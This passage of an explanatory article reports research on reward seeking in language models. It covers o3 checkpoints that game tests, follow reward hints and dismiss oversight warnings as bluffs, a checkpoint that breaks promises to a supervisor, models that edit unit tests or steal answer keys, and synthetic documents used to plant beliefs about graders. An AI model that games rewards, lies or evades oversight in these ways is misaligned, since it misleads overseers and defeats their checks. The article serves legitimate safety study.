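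Later training reduced metagaming in some tests but increased it in another. Between the end of capabilities training and deployment, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in the log scenario, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. It rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent in a test where o3 learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it. OpenAI can't yet say whether the log scenario results improved because the model's motives were better or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

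*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a direct instruction conflicts with a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in o3's capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. The late checkpoint followed some hints even when the researchers wrote them in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes used the hint anyway because it decided the warning was a bluff.

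Such tests are hard to interpret because the model may try to work out from the conflict what its developers want. It often reasoned that they hoped it would be cunning. A model that wanted only to please them could follow the hint for that reason.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Højmark's group, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs before the test. They trained it on synthetic documents about what its grader rewards, then gave it tasks that didn't mention the grader's preferences. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. This definition is broader than choosing reward over the task, so "grader-following" is a better name for what they measured.

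The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy learns from documents that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then write programs that could use either style. If the first copy uses comprehensions much more often than the second, the model is following what the grader rewards rather than what users prefer.

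The opposing preference is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In earlier trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership wanted comprehensions too. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI systems respond, because otherwise the model could imitate the behaviour it had read about.

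Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in both directions. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on longer exercises. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the result isn't just a growing tendency to obey whoever the documents describe.

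They then replaced programming style with honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
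|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. For the late checkpoint, knowing the model's beliefs about its grader would greatly improve a forecast of whether it will lie. Knowing the actual reward function would help only if the model had an accurate idea of it.

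To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The researchers also tested models that had learned to edit unit tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the GPT-OSS model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

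The researchers had first tried putting the same beliefs in the prompt, but this didn't work as a test. Some models recognised that they were being tested and chose the user's preference because they thought the real grader would reward it. With the beliefs in the prompt, the gap didn't grow across the o3 checkpoints, and it shrank on many comparisons.

Training on documents may change more than the intended belief, and the researchers didn't compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, it might only mean the documents hadn't worked. The evidence for an increase comes from one training run. In the comments on their forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers doubts that fake documents will keep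 working on more capable models, which may notice that the claims are false.

### Is it reward that the model wants?

One result of the promise experiment comes close to meeting the strict definition. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time and left the task unfinished. But a model that valued honesty would do the same, and the researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking. The difference between the conditions shows that the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, but other factors may affect it too.

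The experiment also doesn't meet Turner's third condition, since the model never tried to interfere with the reward signal. The Claude model that stole an answer key comes closer, but stealing answers is an unintended way to complete a test. None of these results clearly satisfies all three conditions, so his prediction still stands.

Other evidence suggests that specification gaming is more than a collection of fixed habits. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decision to game a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success earns points. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A fixed habit such as skipping difficult tests wouldn't produce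 either result.

Awareness of a grader can also have fairly minor effects. Anthropic found internal signals of this awareness in Claude Fable 5 and reduced them by editing the model's activations during programming tasks. According to passages quoted in the comments on the *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* post, this lowered the model's reward, but mostly by removing habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. The signals were weaker in deployment than in the training environments, so measurements from one setting may not apply to the other.

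Even if a model pursues reward, we may not be able to tell why. In the comments on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one reader argues that a schemer wouldn't use the hint so blatantly, because that would give it away, and that the late o3 checkpoint therefore looks more like a model that wants reward on the current episode. A researcher involved in the work replies that a schemer might have learned a strong habit of pursuing reward during capabilities training, when nobody had yet penalised it for appearing misaligned. The researcher adds that a schemer might also judge, perhaps correctly, that this much misbehaviour wouldn't delay its deployment.

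Honest tests should in principle separate these cases, but the researcher reports that almost any mention of reward makes the model reason at length about what the testers want it to think. The researcher doubts that the checkpoint is capable enough to pursue a coherent long-term plan, but concludes that we can't tell what kind of reward seeker it is. This uncertainty may hardly affect the forecast for a short programming task. It would matter much more once the model believed that no grader could affect it, since a schemer would then have no further reason to earn reward.
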